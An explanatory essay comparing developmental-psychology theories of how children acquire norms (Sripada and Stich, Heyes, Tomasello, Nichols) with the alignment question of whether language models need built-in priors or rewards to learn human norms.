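# Whether norm-following in language models needs built-in priors or emerges from general learning

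## What counts as a built-in prior, in a child and in a language model

Within a few years of birth, children start to follow the norms of the people around them. They copy what others do, object when someone does it differently, and soon can say what is and isn't allowed. Developmental psychologists disagree about how much of this depends on inherited mental mechanisms specialised for norms and how much on learning. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have a similar disagreement about language models. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Some researchers expect a model to learn human norms if it has enough human data. Others think this will fail unless designers build in the right architecture, reward or stage of training.

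Both disputes depend on the idea of a prior, or inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose two newcomers to a school watch a teacher scold three children who are wearing baseball caps indoors. One concludes that the school bans baseball caps, and the other that it bans anything on the head, including hoods. They saw the same events and both rules fit what they saw, so the difference in their conclusions must come from their priors.

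Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, separates the prior's contribution from the data's:

$$\frac{P(\text{wide} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{wide})}{P(\text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{wide})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{narrow})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior. If caps were the only headgear anyone wore that day, both rules predict the same scoldings, the last fraction equals 1, and the prior settles the matter alone. Now suppose children wore four kinds of headgear in equal numbers and the teacher scolded three offenders at random. Under the narrow rule every offender wears a cap. Under the wide rule one in four does, so three caps in a row has a chance of 1 in 64. The evidence then favours the narrow rule 64 to 1, and a learner who still believes the wide one must have started out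 favouring it by more than that. (Or else he assumed that the teacher wasn't choosing at random, which is a prior too, about where evidence comes from.)

People seem inclined to assume that rules apply widely, at least on the question of whom a rule binds. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight some violations of an unfamiliar rule, all drawn from one of two invented groups, and asked whether the rule applied only to that group. Adults and older children adjusted their answers to the statistics of the examples, while five- and six-year-olds mostly extended the rule to everyone regardless. Both adults and children chose the wide rule more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference would have, but the experiment cannot show where this inclination came from.

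Any learner needs some prior to generalise. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument for this: many generalisations always fit the examples, including some that get every new case wrong. A learner with no prior could memorise the three scoldings but would have nothing to go on when a fourth child walked in wearing a beret. Norm-following therefore needs a prior, and the dispute is over how specific to norms that prior has to be and where it is located.

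A prior can also be weak. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes the success of large neural networks to "soft" biases, which leave a huge range of solutions open but mildly favour the simpler ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that the success of language models counts against the assumption that innate biases must be narrowly linguistic and admit no exceptions, but not against innate biases themselves. Likewise, a general learner that picks up norms has still used a prior of some kind.

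### Where a child's prior could come from

Psychologists call a mental process domain-specific if it does one job, such as handling norms, and domain-general if it does many, as learning from reward does. This distinction is separate from the one between inherited and learned processes, though the two are easy to confuse.

The newcomer with the hood may have inherited a mechanism specialised for norms. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published the best-known proposal in 2006, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes its two parts. An acquisition mechanism picks up cues that a norm exists and infers its content. An execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when it applies, and generates the motivation to obey it and to punish people who don't. The child learns the content of a norm, such as a rule about hats,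 locally rather than inheriting it, but the inference step could include a built-in preference for wide rules.

Alternatively, the newcomer may have inherited general aids to learning. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes a genetic "starter kit" of enlarged capacities to learn and remember, attention drawn to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards. The kit helps a child learn from other people about everything, including norms. On this account, the newcomer extends the ban from caps to hoods much as a child who has burned a hand on one stove avoids other stoves.

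He may also have learned the habit from earlier rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, tested this possibility. People usually take a new rule to forbid causing an outcome but not letting it happen, and one explanation is that this bias is innate. The experimenters taught some participants three rules against causing an outcome and others three rules against allowing one, then gave everyone a new rule to interpret. Those who had learned the "allowing" rules were more likely to read the new rule the same way. Ayars and Nichols call such an expectation about rules in general an overhypothesis. Their result shows that experience can shape a prior about norms, but not that the everyday bias arose this way, since the participants had already learned many rules before the experiment.

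A learned prior can be highly specialised. Reading is the clearest case of a specialised skill that people don't inherit, because writing is too recent for genetic evolution to have built a mechanism for it. Heyes uses the term "cognitive gadget" for a specialised mental process that children build by learning from others and that cultural evolution has shaped.

### Where a language model's prior can sit

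A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Training changes the strengths of the connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and filter a vast body of text. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, then has the network read passages and predict the next word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely next time. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it is likely to follow an angry forum post with more angry text.

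Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, which are scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may be based on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

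A prior can enter at several points, most obviously through the architecture, the wiring that designers choose before learning begins. Convolutional networks, whose wiring favours patterns among neighbouring pixels, learn to classify images from less data than networks without that structure. But architecture may matter less than this suggests. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 models of four architectures by meta-learning, which uses many related tasks to find starting weights from which a new task is quick to learn. In one test, the networks had to learn a concept from five pictured examples. From random weights, they reached 64% to 72% accuracy after 200 training steps, depending on architecture, while from meta-learned weights all four reached 82% to 86% after a single step. Much the same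 bias can evidently come from either the wiring or the initial weights, although every architecture generalised poorly to problems far from those used in meta-learning.

A built-in prior can also lie in the training objective, the task on which training scores the network. English speakers turn "the dog that can bark is asleep" into a question by moving "is", the verb of the main clause. A learner who had met only simpler sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb and produce "can the dog that bark is asleep?" *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five objectives for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, using training data that fit both rules based on sentence structure and rules based on word order. Only the ordinary language-modelling objective consistently led to rules based on structure.

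Designers can also build in a prior through their choice of training data. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a transformer trained on samples from many artificial "languages" and no natural text. This training could teach it only what to expect of structured sequences in general, not English or Chinese. Given numerals in context, the model learned to count, compare quantities and add approximately.

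A reward function can also be counted as a built-in prior. It is the rule, inherited in an animal or written by designers in a machine, that determines which events reinforce behaviour. Calling it a prior stretches the word a little, because it shapes what a learner comes to want as well as what it infers. But like other priors, it affects what a learner takes from the same experience. If one newcomer finds a teacher's displeasure unpleasant and the other is indifferent to it, the same three scoldings will leave them with different habits.

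Language models are trained in stages, so what counts as "built in" depends on which stage one starts from. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that a pretrained network can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from an untrained one. What a model learns in pretraining is therefore a prior for post-training. It includes what some researchers call the alignment prior, the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model draws on when told to act as a character such as an AI assistant. Unlike a newborn, a base model starting post-training has already processed trillions of words, many of them written by people telling one another how to behave. Griffiths and colleagues put a human learner's exposure at 10 million to 100 million words, and they take the gap between human and model exposure as evidence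 that language models lack human-like priors.

### Norms, and how a learner can show them

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group approves or requires, even if no one has stated it as a rule. Laws against theft express norms, and so does the distance people keep when they talk, though few of them could say what that distance is.

Many psychologists define norms as rules. Heyes objects that the clearest examples of rules are sentences, so this definition assumes that norm-followers have something like sentences in their heads, which is one of the things research is supposed to find out. She instead defines normative behaviour by what can be observed, and distinguishes three kinds. Compliance is acting as the group approves. Enforcement is responding warmly when others do what the group approves and coldly when they don't. Commentary is saying what ought to be done. A child who takes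 off his cap at the door complies, one who glares at a friend who keeps his on enforces, and one who says "you're not allowed to wear that in here" comments. An act counts as compliance only to the extent that it matches what the group enforces or says, so taking off a cap because the room is warm is none of these.

A learner can endorse a norm without following it. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four scented stickers to each child in a group aged three to eight. Some had the chance to give stickers to another child, and others said how many they ought to give. Children of every age endorsed an equal split, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds made one. Weak willpower doesn't explain the gap, because in a second study the three- to six-year-olds correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. A learner can also act as a norm requires without being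 able to state it, as when a toddler who can't yet talk about rules hands over a toy because giving has earned hugs before. The distinction is especially important for language models. Pretraining trains them to produce text, so the first thing to expect is that they will talk fluently about norms, and this is weak evidence of how they will act.

### Poverty and wealth of the stimulus

The basic argument for deciding whether a child inherited some part of this is the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky applied to grammar in the 1960s. If children know something before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it, the rest must be innate. Heyes turns this argument into a test with two possible results. She asks whether a child's surroundings hold too little usable information to explain a capacity, or at least enough, which she calls wealth.

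Poverty of the stimulus is evidence for genetic inheritance, while wealth is evidence for learning. When there is wealth, the next step is to see what the child's development varies with. If it varies with features of the present surroundings that a child could learn about alone, or through the simple social learning that many animals share, the evidence favours individual learning. If it varies with information that passes only through distinctively human channels such as conversation and teaching, or with longer-standing features of a society that a particular child may never meet directly, the evidence favours cultural learning. For example, it would be a case of poverty if children extended the hat rule to hoods without ever having seen how people treat any other rule. If the tendency grew with the number of scoldings a child had watched, individual learning would be the better explanation,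 and if it varied with how parents explain rules, cultural learning would be. Researchers can look for such patterns by comparing ages, individuals or groups within a society, whole societies, and species, or by training children and seeing what changes.

The early appearance of a skill doesn't show on its own that the skill is inherited. Children aged three to five can distinguish rules about what people must do from descriptions of what people do, and nativists, who hold that norm-following depends on inherited specialised mechanisms, cite this as evidence. But by the age of three, children have had three years to learn from other people. Adults reveal their attitudes even when they aren't teaching, through tone of voice and remarks about the neighbours. Heyes cites a study in which Western parents discussing a picture book brought up fairness more often when explaining why members of one's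 own group deserve help. An early skill counts as evidence of inheritance only alongside a survey showing that the child had no chance to learn it. Universality is also weak evidence on its own, since societies with similar problems and similar general abilities may arrive at similar solutions.

If someone can establish that a child's input is too poor to teach a rule, that is strong evidence that an inherited mechanism is involved. Rich input shows only that the child could have learned the rule, and an inherited mechanism might still be responsible. A deeper difficulty is that the same input can be enough for one kind of learner and too little for another. Moral nativists point out that parents seldom explain what a rule covers and mostly say "no!" or "don't!". Partington and colleagues accept that description of the input but reply that a learner who reasons statistically can infer what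 a rule covers from a few violations.

Neural networks allow a more direct check, because experimenters control everything the learner receives. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested how networks learn grammar from amounts of text realistic for a child. The networks learned the disputed constructions from surprisingly little input, which is evidence that the input is rich rather than poor. But the amount of input and direct evidence could not by themselves account for human-like learning. Adding any of three built-in biases, two linguistic and one general, improved the networks' grammar overall but did not consistently make them as efficient as children at learning those constructions. So even for grammar, where the poverty argument began, evidence that the input is sufficient has not explained how children learn from it so efficiently.

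### Four views

In developmental science, nativists about norm psychology, such as Sripada and Stich, hold that children inherit mechanisms specialised for acquiring and enforcing norms and learn the content from those around them. Heyes holds that children inherit general-purpose learning and acquire their specialised ways of thinking about norms from other people. In alignment research, Steven Byrnes proposes that human norm-following rests on an inborn "Approval Reward", which fires when other people, real or imagined, seem pleased with us. He also proposes that a machine won't come to care about norms in the human way unless designers give it something similar. The opposing view is that a general learner with simple rewards and enough human text can acquire human values without a purpose-built social reward.

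## The case for inherited machinery specialised for norms

Most nativists about norms think children inherit machinery for acquiring rules, not knowledge of any particular rules. Sripada and Stich, in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006, reprinted 2012), looked for rules that hold in every society and doubted there are any. "Murder is wrong" doesn't count, because "murder" already means a killing that isn't allowed. The ban on incest within the nuclear family comes closest, but brothers and sisters married fairly often in Egypt under Roman rule. Some broad themes recur almost everywhere, but the particular rules differ enormously. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America permit violence to settle disputes and admire displays of fighting spirit. Children acquire the norms of whichever group they grow up in, regardless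 of their ancestry.

### How the machinery would work

In Sripada and Stich's model, when the newcomer watches a teacher scold children for wearing caps, his acquisition mechanism infers a ban on caps and passes it to a store of rules. He can't decide to switch this process on or off, though it may wind down after adolescence.

Sripada and Stich don't settle which cues the mechanism responds to. Punishment can't be the only one, because children learn some rules that they have never seen anyone break. Explicit instruction probably helps. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of children breaking rules in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a toddler classroom in New York State, and found that the children often heard explicit instructions, commands and threats. Sripada and Stich also don't settle how the rule is stored. It might resemble a sentence, or it might be a set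 of remembered cases, with the child judging a new act by its similarity to them.

The model's boldest claim is that once a rule is in the store, the execution mechanism automatically produces a motive to comply with it for its own sake and a motive to punish people who break it. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, point out that people also follow many rules out of prudence or fear. They suppose that the mind keeps those rules elsewhere, where they don't automatically produce either motive. A pupil who takes off his cap only to avoid detention may know the rule as well as anyone, but he has no reason to keep it off in an empty building or to resent a classmate who leaves his on.

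The machinery may also favour some norms over others. Sripada and Stich use the term "Pac-Man thesis" for the idea that children absorb whatever norms surround them, and they suspect it is false. The philosopher Shaun Nichols compared etiquette manuals from sixteenth-century northern Europe with present-day manners and found that rules against disgusting acts were more likely to have survived than other rules. A slight tendency to notice or remember such rules could make them common over many generations, even if no one inherits the rules themselves.

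Defenders of "moral grammar" go further and propose that learning selects among a limited set of possible moralities. The essay *A universal grammar of [mental] life*, published by Edge, describes this as pruning. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), John Mikhail asks whether a theory of morality can be modelled on Chomsky's theory of Universal Grammar. In Chomsky's theory, children inherit abstract principles with a few settings that experience fixes, so they could not learn a language outside the range those settings allow. Some advocates of moral grammar, including Mikhail, add that a few norms may themselves be innate, perhaps those against incest or intentional harm.

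There are more ways for this view to be wrong. The exceptions that Sripada and Stich list count against innate norms, but not against inherited limits on the form a norm can take. Yet even the form seems to vary. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, the weight given to intentions relative to outcomes varies across people and contexts, and some scholars consider this a major difference between cultures. A defender can treat that weight as one of the theory's settings, but unless those settings are specified in advance, the theory can accommodate almost any finding.

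### Why it might have evolved

Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (2011), propose how such machinery could have evolved. At some point, our ancestors' shared know-how about tools, fire and food outgrew what one person could discover alone. Natural selection then favoured good learners, especially those who copied successful, prestigious or typical members of their group. This copying made people within a group more alike, which put anyone who differed at a disadvantage. For example, someone who used the wrong gesture for a viper endangered everyone, including themselves.

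In mathematical models, damage to reputation, punishment and costly signals can each sustain a behaviour once it is common, even if it benefits nobody. This helps explain why some societies have kept norms as harmful as deforming infants' skulls. Groups whose norms happened to support cooperation tended to outcompete others, so cooperative norms spread. Once people lived under enforced rules, genes that helped their bearers spot the local rules quickly and want to follow them would have spread too. Because the rules differed from place to place, selection would have favoured the ability to learn them over innate knowledge of a fixed list. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) still discuss norm psychology as one of the key hypotheses about how culture and genes together produced human cooperation.

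In *The moral psychology of obligation* (2020), Michael Tomasello traces the feeling of "I don't want to, but I have to" to a different inheritance, the human ability to form shared intentions and act as a "we". Some chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, but they don't reproach a partner who performs badly or make excuses for themselves. Tomasello argues that early humans came to depend on collaboration for food, so they had to find good partners and be good partners themselves. They also began to protest at bad treatment, which gave a partner a chance to improve before the partnership ended. In his account, each person then came to hold themselves to what "we" expect.

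According to Tomasello, children develop this sense of obligation between the ages of one and three, through learning guided by maturation. They feel it mostly or only towards partners in a joint activity at first, and later extend it to their cultural group. The account therefore relies on something inherited and distinctively human, but its function is collaboration, and norms develop out of that. If Tomasello is right, small children should feel bound to partners before they feel bound by rules in general, whereas nothing in Sripada and Stich's mechanism requires a partnership to come first.

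### Four arguments for innateness

Sripada and Stich cite four kinds of evidence: norms are universal, they are important, they appear early without teaching, and people follow them for their own sake. Heyes accepts most of these facts but objects that none of them shows whether norm-following comes from inherited, specialised machinery or from general learning among other people.

The argument from universality is that norms and sanctions exist in every known society, including groups that have long been isolated, so they probably didn't spread from one recent source. There is also no society where some people reliably pick up the local norms while many others don't. Heyes replies that societies could have arrived at norms independently. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, also accepts that morality is found everywhere but is unpersuaded by the evidence that it is innate.

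Heyes adds that societies differ in how much norms matter to them. India and Japan have many strict norms, while the Netherlands and Ukraine have fewer and tolerate more deviance. Nativists can reply that in Kelly and Stich's version of the model, each stored rule can specify how serious a breach is, and children could learn this along with the rest of the rule. But the more variation the machinery can accommodate, the less we can infer about it from the fact that norms exist everywhere.

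The argument from importance is the weakest of the four. Norms govern food, sex and status, all of which affect how many children people leave, so selection could act on how well people followed them. But reading is important too, and nobody inherits a mechanism for it. Heyes distinguishes "Big Special" adaptations, such as a dedicated mechanism for inferring rules, from "Small Ordinary" ones, such as a better memory or a greater liking for approval. Either could have made our ancestors better at following norms. Chudek and Henrich's history gives a reason for selection to favour norm-followers, but several of the abilities they describe, such as copying the majority, help with learning to cook as much as with learning what is forbidden.

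The evidence on development is more mixed. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, much of the variation in adults' fairness norms was already present among nine-year-olds. A comparison of Hyde Park, Illinois, with Bhubaneswar, India, found that most differences in moral norms were in place by age seven. These results mostly show that children learn their own group's norms well.

Sripada and Stich have a better point about enforcement. Adults tell children not to hit babies, but they seldom tell them to be angry with people who do, and children get angry anyway. Even three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from how an adult showed them. If children enforce norms without any chance to learn enforcement, that would be a real case of poverty of the stimulus. But children who have never been told to get angry at people who break norms have probably often seen others do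 it, at home and in the playground. Nativists would need evidence of children who enforce norms despite having rarely seen anyone else do so, and Sripada and Stich don't cite any.

The last argument is about motivation. People tip in roadside restaurants they will never visit again, and many cooperate in anonymous games they know they will play only once. They also seem to want wrongdoers to suffer, not just stop. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues showed people films of a wrong being done and offered them different endings. Viewers preferred the wrongdoer to suffer publicly and to know why, and they rejected an ending in which he felt genuine remorse and became a better person. Heyes agrees that such motives exist but sees no reason people couldn't acquire them, since an act that has often brought approval can become rewarding in itself.

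Heyes also presents evidence against a specialised mechanism. Such a mechanism should distinguish what people must do from what they tend to do, yet children and adults regularly confuse the two. In one experiment, adults learned about an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar" by seeing examples of various lengths and how good each was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar blended the common length with the good one. A nativist could reply that false alarms did our ancestors little harm, so selection favoured a mechanism that treats common behaviour as required. Heyes calls this a fudge unless someone specifies when the error would have been beneficial and shows that people make it in those conditions. Alternatively, the mechanism might rely on a general bias towards copying the majority, but then anything specialised for norms would explain less of the behaviour.

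### The dispute over costly punishment

The most precise evidence for an intrinsic motive to punish comes from economic games, and Sripada and Stich rely heavily on an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. They put 240 people into groups of four and gave each player 20 units of money per round, to keep or to invest in a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If player $i$ invested $g_i$, that player's earnings before any punishment were

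$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j$$

Each unit invested therefore returned 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the investor, who lost 0.6 whatever the others did. Each player earned 32 if everyone invested everything and 20 if nobody invested. A lone free rider among three full investors earned 44.

In one condition, players learned after each round what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 from any of them. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round and kept identities secret, so punishers could not build a reputation or benefit if a free rider later contributed more. Over six rounds, 84.3% of players punished someone at least once and 34.3% did so at least five times. In later games, bystanders who had lost nothing also paid to punish. Other adults paid to punish even when they believed the offender would never find out, which rules out deterrence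 as the motive.

Punishment by uninvolved third parties is hard to find outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews studies in which people recorded how they responded to violations in daily life. They rarely confronted the offender, and more often gossiped about them or avoided them. Those who did confront someone had usually suffered from the offence themselves or cared about the victim. Ethnographers report that third-party punishment is rare in small-scale societies too. Heyes suspects that laboratory games exaggerate the motive to punish because an experimenter is always watching, and players may want to impress him. Players may also bring habits from ordinary life, where, unlike in the games, they meet the same people again and punishing a cheat can benefit them.

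Sripada and Stich anticipated part of this. They claim only that sufficiently severe violations produce a motive to punish, and a person may have good reasons not to act on it. Confronting a stranger can be dangerous, whereas deducting money from his earnings in an anonymous experiment is safe. They also count criticism, avoidance and exclusion as punishment, so shunning a cheat fits their model. Chudek and Henrich's account depends even less on costly punishment, since in some of their models people enforce a norm by refusing to help those with a bad reputation. They also expect results to vary between societies, because players bring local norms about money and strangers into the game, and willingness to punish does vary with community size.

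These replies support the existence of a motive to punish but weaken the argument from it to specialised machinery. If punishment usually means gossip or avoidance, then much of it requires little sacrifice and may benefit the punisher, who avoids a bad partner and warns friends. If the motive often stays hidden, the games remain the best evidence for it, and it is hard to rule out the influence of an audience and old habits in those games. Heyes herself thinks the claim that people are intrinsically motivated to punish is well supported, but she disputes that the motive is peculiar to humans or to norms. Chimpanzees punish others who steal their food, and laboratory rats and mice will work for the chance to fight. But a chimpanzee that retaliates over its own food is not defending a rule on behalf of others, and researchers have found little evidence that chimpanzees punish as third parties.

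### What a learner without the machinery would be like

None of these nativists applies the theory to machines, so its predictions for a general learner such as a language model have to be inferred. The clearest prediction concerns the execution mechanism, which turns stored rules into motives. A learner without it could discover that people in some group disapprove of hats indoors, and could describe the rule perfectly, without being moved to follow it. Any compliance would depend on other motives, such as reward, and should weaken where the reward stops or nobody can detect a violation.

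In Sripada and Stich's model, a child who acquires a rule becomes motivated both to follow it and to enforce it. A general learner rewarded only for obeying a new rule would have no special reason to object when others broke it, unless its earlier experience had linked obeying rules with enforcing them. Without an acquisition mechanism, it might need more examples to tell a requirement from a habit, although the stagnar experiment suggests that people aren't especially good at this either. If moral grammar is right, such a learner should find real moralities no easier to learn than ones that no human society could adopt. Tomasello's account suggests that it would treat its partners as tools, much as chimpanzees do on a hunt, and feel no obligation towards them.

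Language models complicate all of these tests because they learn from text that humans wrote. If people do have specialised machinery, that text is full of its products, such as apologies, complaints and arguments about who behaved badly. A model could learn from these that someone who accepts a rule usually objects when others break it, and reproduce the pattern without having the machinery. Its success would show that a general learner can learn the pattern from enough human data, but not that children learn it that way. A sharper test would use a rule that appears nowhere in the training text, reward the model only for following it, and see whether the model also objects when others break it.

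## The case for general learning plus culture

Heyes thinks that two kinds of mental process produce norm-following. Implicit processes are fast, automatic and mostly unconscious. Humans share them with many other animals, and they are enough for a small child to comply with norms and enforce them. Explicit processes are slower and deliberate, and they let a child think about what people expect, allow or forbid. Children build them from reasoning and mindreading, helped by what others say. On this view, only the explicit processes are specialised for norms, and they are passed on through culture rather than genes.

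### How a rewarded act becomes its own reward

A toddler learns to give the same way she learns to reach. Some movements of her arm tend to end with a toy in her hand, and others, which an adult would call giving, tend to end with a hug. She can also learn by watching. If she has often eaten while others ate, or felt upset while others were upset, then the good and bad things that happen to other people come to matter to her. Seeing another child hand over a toy and get a hug therefore makes handing over toys more attractive. Rats and birds can learn from each other this way too.

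*Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) argues that children could learn to be affected by other people's feelings rather than inherit this response. Newborns cry more at a recording of their own crying than at another newborn's, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. That would be odd if they had an inborn sympathy for others, but it makes sense if they have learned to link the sound of their own cries with distress. In another study, adults saw smiles while grimacing, or grimaces while smiling. After only 16 such pairings, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile. That is very little practice for overturning an inherited response, although a response that is easy to reverse may still be inborn.

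Heyes uses similar principles to explain how people come to follow a norm for its own sake. Her example is a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first she stands because adults reward her with smiles and attention. With repetition, standing can become a habit that she would struggle to break even if told to stop. It can also become enjoyable through what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Each time, she feels her body rise and sees the room from higher up, and then the smiles come. These sensations accompany the reward so often that they become rewarding themselves in that setting. She then stands because she enjoys it, even without hoping for a smile.

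Sripada and Stich also think that people follow norms for their own sake, but their account and Heyes's differ over how long this motive should last. Sripada and Stich's store protects a rule from change once a child has acquired it. Heyes's implicit processes have no such store, so they should keep adjusting to experience, though with some inertia. People acting on these processes alone would comply with whatever is common and has recently been rewarded, even if it harms them or their group.

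Norm enforcement can begin with a liking for the familiar. People and other animals tend to prefer things they have met before and to find surprises unpleasant. Since approved behaviour is usually common, a child who sees it feels comfortable and acts warmly, while unusual behaviour makes her uneasy and unfriendly. Her reactions reward people who conform and punish those who don't, even if she doesn't intend to influence anyone. One study offers some support for the link between mood and punishment. After watching unrelated videos, people who had been made happy donated more and punished less than people who had been made angry. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since it would make a child as cold towards an unusually generous classmate as towards an unusually mean one. Heyes adds ordinary reward learning. A child discovers that shouting "Stop!" makes people stop, and sometimes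 a nearby adult smiles at her for it.

Heyes also cites evidence that people can comply with a norm without enforcing it. People who have lived or played under institutions that effectively punish stinginess give more in economic games, but they are no more likely to punish stingy players. In Sripada and Stich's model, anyone who had acquired a norm of giving should be motivated both to give and to punish those who don't. Sripada and Stich could reply that these people had only learned to be prudent and had never stored a norm. But in that case, much ordinary decency may not involve the mechanism they propose.

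### How talk builds thinking about rules

Heyes holds that explicit thinking about norms starts when children notice what others expect of them. A child who shares toys because sharing brings smiles, for example, eventually notices that people smile because they expected her to share. Explicit thinking about norms takes some grasp of what others expect and some ability to reason about what is allowed or required. Neither is specialised for norms at first, but years of hearing and arguing about remarks such as "you have to take turns" turn the combination into a specialised skill.

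Talk also changes what the child feels. At first, not helping someone just feels unpleasant. Once she knows a rule about helping, she can experience that discomfort as guilt, and her discomfort when others don't help as righteous anger. Because she can punish herself with guilt, her good behaviour depends less on whether anyone is watching.

Several findings suggest that this kind of thinking depends on other people:

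- Children in China help those they have seen helping others from about the age of three, and children in Germany from about five.
- Parents who often use verbs such as "must" and "should" have children who use them often.
- Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but they can find it when they explain the story to an adult.
- Ten- to fifteen-year-olds make more progress in reasoning about moral dilemmas if their parents and friends draw out their opinions and check that they have understood them.
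- Between the ages of 5 and 86, scores on tests of moral reasoning rise with years of schooling.

Most of these findings are correlations with other possible explanations. Parents pass on their genes to their children as well as teaching them verbs, and thoughtful teenagers may prompt better conversation from the people around them. The finding about stories is less open to this objection, but it shows children using an ability rather than acquiring it. The tests of moral reasoning also measure comments on moral questions rather than compliance with norms.

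Heyes's claim about culture also requires people to learn from others, so that what they come to know depends on what others know. A girl who discovers that her father shouts when she draws on the wall has learned something about him, but she learns from him when she comes to share his view that walls aren't for drawing on. This kind of learning lets skills pass down the generations and improve on the way. In West Africa, for example, children learn from adults how to make bitter cassava safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it. Trying to work out this process alone would probably be fatal, because bitter cassava can cause cyanide poisoning if it isn't properly prepared.

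Heyes proposes that ways of thinking about norms also spread this way, because groups whose ways worked well passed them on to more people. None of the findings above tests that claim. In 2019 she wrote that she had not yet found out whether morality is a gadget, and that it might have no dedicated mental processes. Her later theory does include one such process, explicit thinking about norms.

The order of development matters in Heyes's theory. She suspects that a child who had never complied with or enforced norms would struggle to understand talk about them, because it would explain little in the child's own life. A language model learns in something like the reverse order, first from commentary in pretraining and then from rewards for its own conduct. Heyes doesn't discuss machines, but her theory gives some reason to doubt that learning from commentary alone would make a model comply.

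### What Heyes allows as inherited

Heyes accepts that the implicit processes are largely innate, and that genetic evolution has adjusted them in humans to give children their starter kit of better learning and memory, attention to faces and voices, and sensitivity to social rewards. These adjustments probably reinforce one another, since a baby who looks at faces more will see more smiles, and one who enjoys smiles more will learn more from each one.

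Heyes makes an important concession in accepting that children inherit a sensitivity to social rewards. A child indifferent to smiles might still learn what makes adults smile, but she would have little reason to act on that knowledge. Heyes and the nativists therefore agree that children inherit something social, but disagree about whether any of it is specifically for norms.

Some critics argue that if thinking about norms helped people survive for thousands of generations, genes that made this skill easier to acquire should have spread until children needed hardly any help to learn it. Biologists call this process Baldwinisation. Heyes replies that such genes would have brought little benefit if children could already learn the skill easily and reliably from the people around them.

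She also points to research on fear of snakes, which many psychologists thought depended on a special learning mechanism. Snakes catch people's attention more readily than flowers, but a learned fear of snakes fades as fast as a learned fear of something harmless, and instructions change both fears equally well. In this case, evolution seems to have changed what people notice but not how they learn. The comparison with norms is indirect, but the research shows that a long-standing danger need not produce a new kind of learning.

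### Working out a rule from a few violations

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues also think children learn norms with general abilities, but they credit children with more sophisticated reasoning. In their "rational learning" account, a learner considers several possible rules and weighs them against the evidence, roughly following Bayes' rule.

Suppose a school canteen sells 16 items, of which 4 are drinks. A new pupil sees the librarian tell off three people, each of whom has brought in a drink. The library may ban only drinks (the narrow rule) or everything from the canteen (the wide rule). Assume that each offender is equally likely to have any of the items that the true rule covers. The chance that all three have the particular drinks she saw is then $(1/4)^3$ under the narrow rule and $(1/16)^3$ under the wide one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by $4^3$,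 or 64 to 1. If she began by thinking the wide rule 10 times as likely, the result is

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{wide} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{1}{10} \times \left(\frac{16}{4}\right)^3 = 6.4$$

After one offender, she should still prefer the wide rule by 2.5 to 1. After two, she should prefer the narrow rule by 1.6 to 1, and after three by 6.4 to 1. She can learn that sandwiches are allowed without being told, because if the rule forbade them, their absence from the offences would become a suspicious coincidence. A single telling-off over a sandwich would rule out the narrow rule.

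To compare the two rules, the pupil must also have both in mind, which for many moral rules takes rich concepts. She needs a concept of cause to consider whether a rule forbids causing harm but not allowing it, and a concept of intention to consider whether it forbids only deliberate harm. As Heyes points out, the account assumes that children inherit these concepts, along with the concept of an agent. None of them is specific to norms, so the account still counts against specialised norm machinery. But it relies on much more inherited knowledge than Heyes's implicit processes, which track only how common an act is and what follows it.

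### Why people assume rules apply widely

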